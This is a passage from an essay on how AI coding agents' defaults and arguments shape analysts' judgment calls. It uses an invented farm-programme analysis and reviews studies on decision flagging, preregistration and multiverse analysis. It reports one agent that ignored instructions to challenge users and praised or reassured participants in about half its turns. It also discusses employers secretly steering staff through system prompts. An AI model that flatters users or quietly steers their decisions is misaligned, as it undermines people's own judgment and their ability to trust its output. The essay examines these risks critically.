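A few experiments have used questions without a right answer. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) describes one in which people judged trolley dilemmas, where saving several people means sacrificing one, and a language model argued against their answers. The counterarguments substantially influenced people's judgments and sometimes reversed them, especially when people were unsure of their answer or found the dilemma difficult.

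This suggests that a case for the other option could offset much of the first case's influence. But it also suggests that analysts might follow whichever case they read last. An agent could present the two cases in random order so that neither option gains an advantage across many analysts, though the order could still determine an individual analyst's choice.

Both cases would also have to be equally strong, and Claude might argue less well for options it doesn't normally choose. In the trial, the agent persuaded people in both directions, which is somewhat reassuring, but it only had to make one case at a time.

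If the agent argues both sides, the analyst has more to read and could end up more torn. Tversky and Shafir found that torn people more often take the default, so the agent should present both cases before it has written the code for either option.

### Marking decisions as they arise

An agent can argue both sides of a decision only if it treats the decision as a choice. Before writing any code for the farm data, it could say, "I am about to measure productivity as yield per hectare. Yield per unit of operating cost is a reasonable alternative." This would help most with defaults that the agent would otherwise apply without comment.

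Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a tool of this kind, called Sidecar, in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*. Sidecar is a panel beside the main chat that follows the agent's work and lists decisions the agent has made without asking. Sixteen people worked on a web app or a video with and without it. With Sidecar, they noticed choices they had never specified and would otherwise have discovered only in the finished product. They also reported considering alternatives they wouldn't have thought of themselves.

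Participants' mental workload also rose. They welcomed the extra thinking about the task, but they also spent effort working out how the panel's suggestions related to the main conversation, particularly when the suggestions were about work several steps ahead. The study relied heavily on self-reports and didn't measure how often participants overruled the agent, so they may have noticed more of its decisions but left most of them in place.

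Too many flags could defeat the purpose. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* acknowledges that users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval. An analysis can easily contain a hundred small decisions, and if an agent flagged them all, the choice of productivity measure would be hard to notice among file names and chart colours. If the agent flags only the important ones, the analyst depends on its judgment about what is important. A sensible rule would be to flag any choice that could move the estimate across the board's threshold, but the agent would have to try the alternatives to identify those choices.

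### Whether agents follow such instructions

Turner thinks that users can get much of this today with a carefully written AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents. They could use it to tell the agent to state its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. This takes almost no effort, but users need to check that it works.

Nepal and colleagues found in their audit that the career agent challenged participants in 1.2% of its turns, although its instructions told it to ask "gently challenging follow-up questions". It never challenged 55% of participants during the whole programme. Under an earlier version of the instructions, which did not ask for challenges, the rate was 1.1%. The instructions also told the agent not to validate everything automatically, yet it praised or reassured participants in about half of its turns.

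It did better on rules anyone could check by counting. It kept 72% of its replies within a two-sentence limit, although compliance fell from 82% early in a session to 62% after the fifteenth turn. If coding agents drift in the same way, an instruction to present alternatives might work for the productivity measure but fade before the analyst reaches the farm weights.

GPT-4o is an old model, and the two versions of the instructions went to different groups of people. The human coders also agreed less about what counts as a challenge than about anything else they coded, though no plausible disagreement would turn 1% into a common behaviour. A newer model may well do better. Claude Opus 4.8 clearly followed its instructions to take a side in Anthropic's trial, because the coin flips could hardly have had such a large effect if it hadn't. But arguing for one option is a different task from questioning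 a user who seems content.

Nepal and colleagues recommend writing rules that someone can check against the transcript. For Greenfields, "encourage critical thinking" could become "before writing code for any of these four decisions, name one alternative and one reason to prefer it". The user could then count how often the agent complied. Where no wording works, they suggest using a second model only to raise one counterpoint per session. They haven't tested whether either change improves people's decisions, and an agent could satisfy the Greenfields rule by naming an alternative and giving a weak reason to prefer it.

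### Fixing the plan in advance

The analyst could also make all four decisions before opening the data, as researchers do when they register a plan. Her plan might specify yield per operating cost, difference-in-differences, enrolled farms and equal weights, with a reason for each. Neither she nor the agent could then choose a measure because of the result it gave.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) shows how much freedom such a plan removes. Its example is a test of whether language models anchor on numbers they have just seen. Combining nine models with different prompts, anchors, questions and rules for outliers gave 2,430 ways to run the test.

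That is an argument against choosing by results, which is a different problem from deferring to an agent. A plan protects the analyst's judgment only if she writes it without the agent. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, Claude presents its intended steps for the user to review, edit and approve before it carries them out. The analyst would see the productivity measure while it is still easy to change, but because Claude would have written the plan, it would again be the first to propose an answer.

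Private plans are also easy to drop. One analyst gave up a detailed plan in a one-line reply. Registration makes a change of plan visible, even if it doesn't prevent one. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026), for example, discloses that removing outliers was a departure from its registered plan, so readers can judge whether that was reasonable.

The main drawback is rigidity. If a third of the farms turn out to have no cost records, the analyst can't use the planned measure and has to choose another, and she will probably ask the agent for help.

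### Running every defensible combination

The analyst can have the agent run every combination of options instead of choosing one option for each decision, an approach researchers call a multiverse analysis. A coding agent could probably run the 16 Greenfields combinations in minutes.

The invented example from earlier shows what the board would gain. Two of the decisions are enough, if we also suppose that farms outside the programme would gain nothing on the cost measure:

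| Measure | Enrolled farms | Full membership |
|---|---|---|
| Yield per hectare | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| Yield per operating cost | 1.9% | 0.8% |

A board would expand the programme if it saw only the 6.0%, but with all four figures it would realise that the answer depends on what it wants to know. It shouldn't simply side with the three figures that agree, because each one measures something different. If the board cares about the harvests of farms that already take advice, 6.0% is the right figure, however many of the others fall below the threshold.

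Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested how people respond to such displays. They asked 48 novice analysts whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and what helps capuchin monkeys win fights. Defensible analyses of the same data gave results ranging from positive to negative. Participants stated their beliefs, saw results they thought an AI had produced, and stated their beliefs again. For one question they saw a single analysis, always the one with the highest or lowest result in the set, and for the other they saw three or nine analyses side by side.

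Participants who saw alternative analyses relied much less on the extreme results, and their weight of advice was 0.28 lower. Their final beliefs were also closer to the middle of the range. They spent 138 more seconds on the display and found it more demanding. Showing nine analyses seemed to have little more effect than showing three, but the groups were too small to be sure.

This experiment resembles the farm task more than most do, because its questions had no single right answer. It also supports the idea that people need prompting, because few participants suggested a specific alternative on their own when the researchers asked what they would try next.

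The benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately chose the most misleading single result for comparison, whereas an agent's default may lie near the middle of the range. Participants who saw several conflicting analyses moved towards the middle but were almost as certain as those who saw one, giving a range of plausible answers that was only slightly wider, if at all. A board might likewise average the four figures and miss the more important point, that it hasn't yet decided what it means by productivity.

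Running every combination also makes it easier to cheat. An analyst who wants the programme to survive can run all 16 and report only the most favourable one. The method helps only if she reports them all. Somebody also has to decide which options are defensible enough to include, and if the agent draws up that list, its preferences can influence which options are included.

### What a signature is worth

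The trial's results make an analyst's signature weaker evidence that she weighed the alternatives. She still accepts responsibility for the report by signing it, so the board can hold her to it no matter who proposed the productivity measure.

Before signing off on work, Turner wants to be able to explain why the choices fit the research question and how the conclusions might change under other choices. Most of the Greenfields analysts could probably have given the first explanation by repeating the agent's arguments. The second is harder to give that way, because someone has to run the alternatives.

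KIberblick suggests recording in each report which alternatives the agent proposed and which ones the author examined. That would tell the board far more than a general statement that the author used AI. KIberblick reports that Herdağdelen and colleagues also advise teams to identify which decisions need a person's own judgment and to set aside time for them. Some of those decisions should go to someone other than the analyst. If the board said in a five-minute conversation whether it cares about harvests or costs, the agent's preference would hardly matter.

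Article 14 of the EU AI Act already addresses part of the problem by requiring companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, described in the article as a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". This wording covers judgment calls better than the formal definition does, because people can rely on an output automatically even when it isn't wrong.

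The duty doesn't apply yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). An evaluation of a farm programme would probably fall outside the rules anyway, since the Act's high-risk uses are in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. Awareness may not achieve much by itself either, since people's attitudes shifted in the experiments with biased autocomplete even when the researchers had warned them.

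### Steering staff through system prompts

In the trial, a coin flip determined which way the agent leaned, but an employer could choose the direction. Lasser imagines companies translating their core values into a system prompt and adding it to every agent their staff use. Employees would still be free to decide each case, but their decisions overall would shift toward what the company wanted. If the Greenfields cooperative wanted small farms to count as much as large ones, it could tell all of its agents to favour equal weights.

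If the cooperative did this openly, staff could read and dispute the prompt much as they would a written policy. Lasser sees some advantages in this, since a company would have to spell out what it really wants, and an inspector could check whether the prompt includes the corporate responsibility advertised on the company's website. She also wonders whether citizens might one day vote on parts of the system prompt for their government's agents.

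If the cooperative did it secretly, its analysts would be in the same position as those in the trial, signing reports as their own judgment when management had settled part of the answer in advance. The remedies above would offer only partial protection. Notes made before prompting would still reveal a pattern if many analysts kept changing their minds in the same direction, but a hidden instruction to favour one side might override an instruction to present both.

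Lasser also worries about the open version. If everyone's decisions lean the same way, an organisation loses the friction and variety that might have stopped a bad idea, and could end up with a "monoculture" prone to catastrophic failure. AI companies can also train values into a model, and trained values are much harder to inspect than a prompt. She thinks this gives the companies a power that nobody should have without a democratic mandate.

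Lasser doubts that the effect would be as large on important or value-laden questions, and the evidence on this is mixed. Physicians studied by Barrit and colleagues often followed harmful advice, so a serious subject is not enough to protect people, though these physicians were working through case descriptions, not treating patients. Biased autocomplete has shifted opinions on the death penalty, but nobody has measured that effect on a scale comparable with the 72 points.

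Even a much smaller effect could change many of an organisation's decisions. If the flip rate were only 10 points, reversing the agents' lean would change about 100 of every 1,000 decisions, and each of those could still look reasonable to a reviewer.
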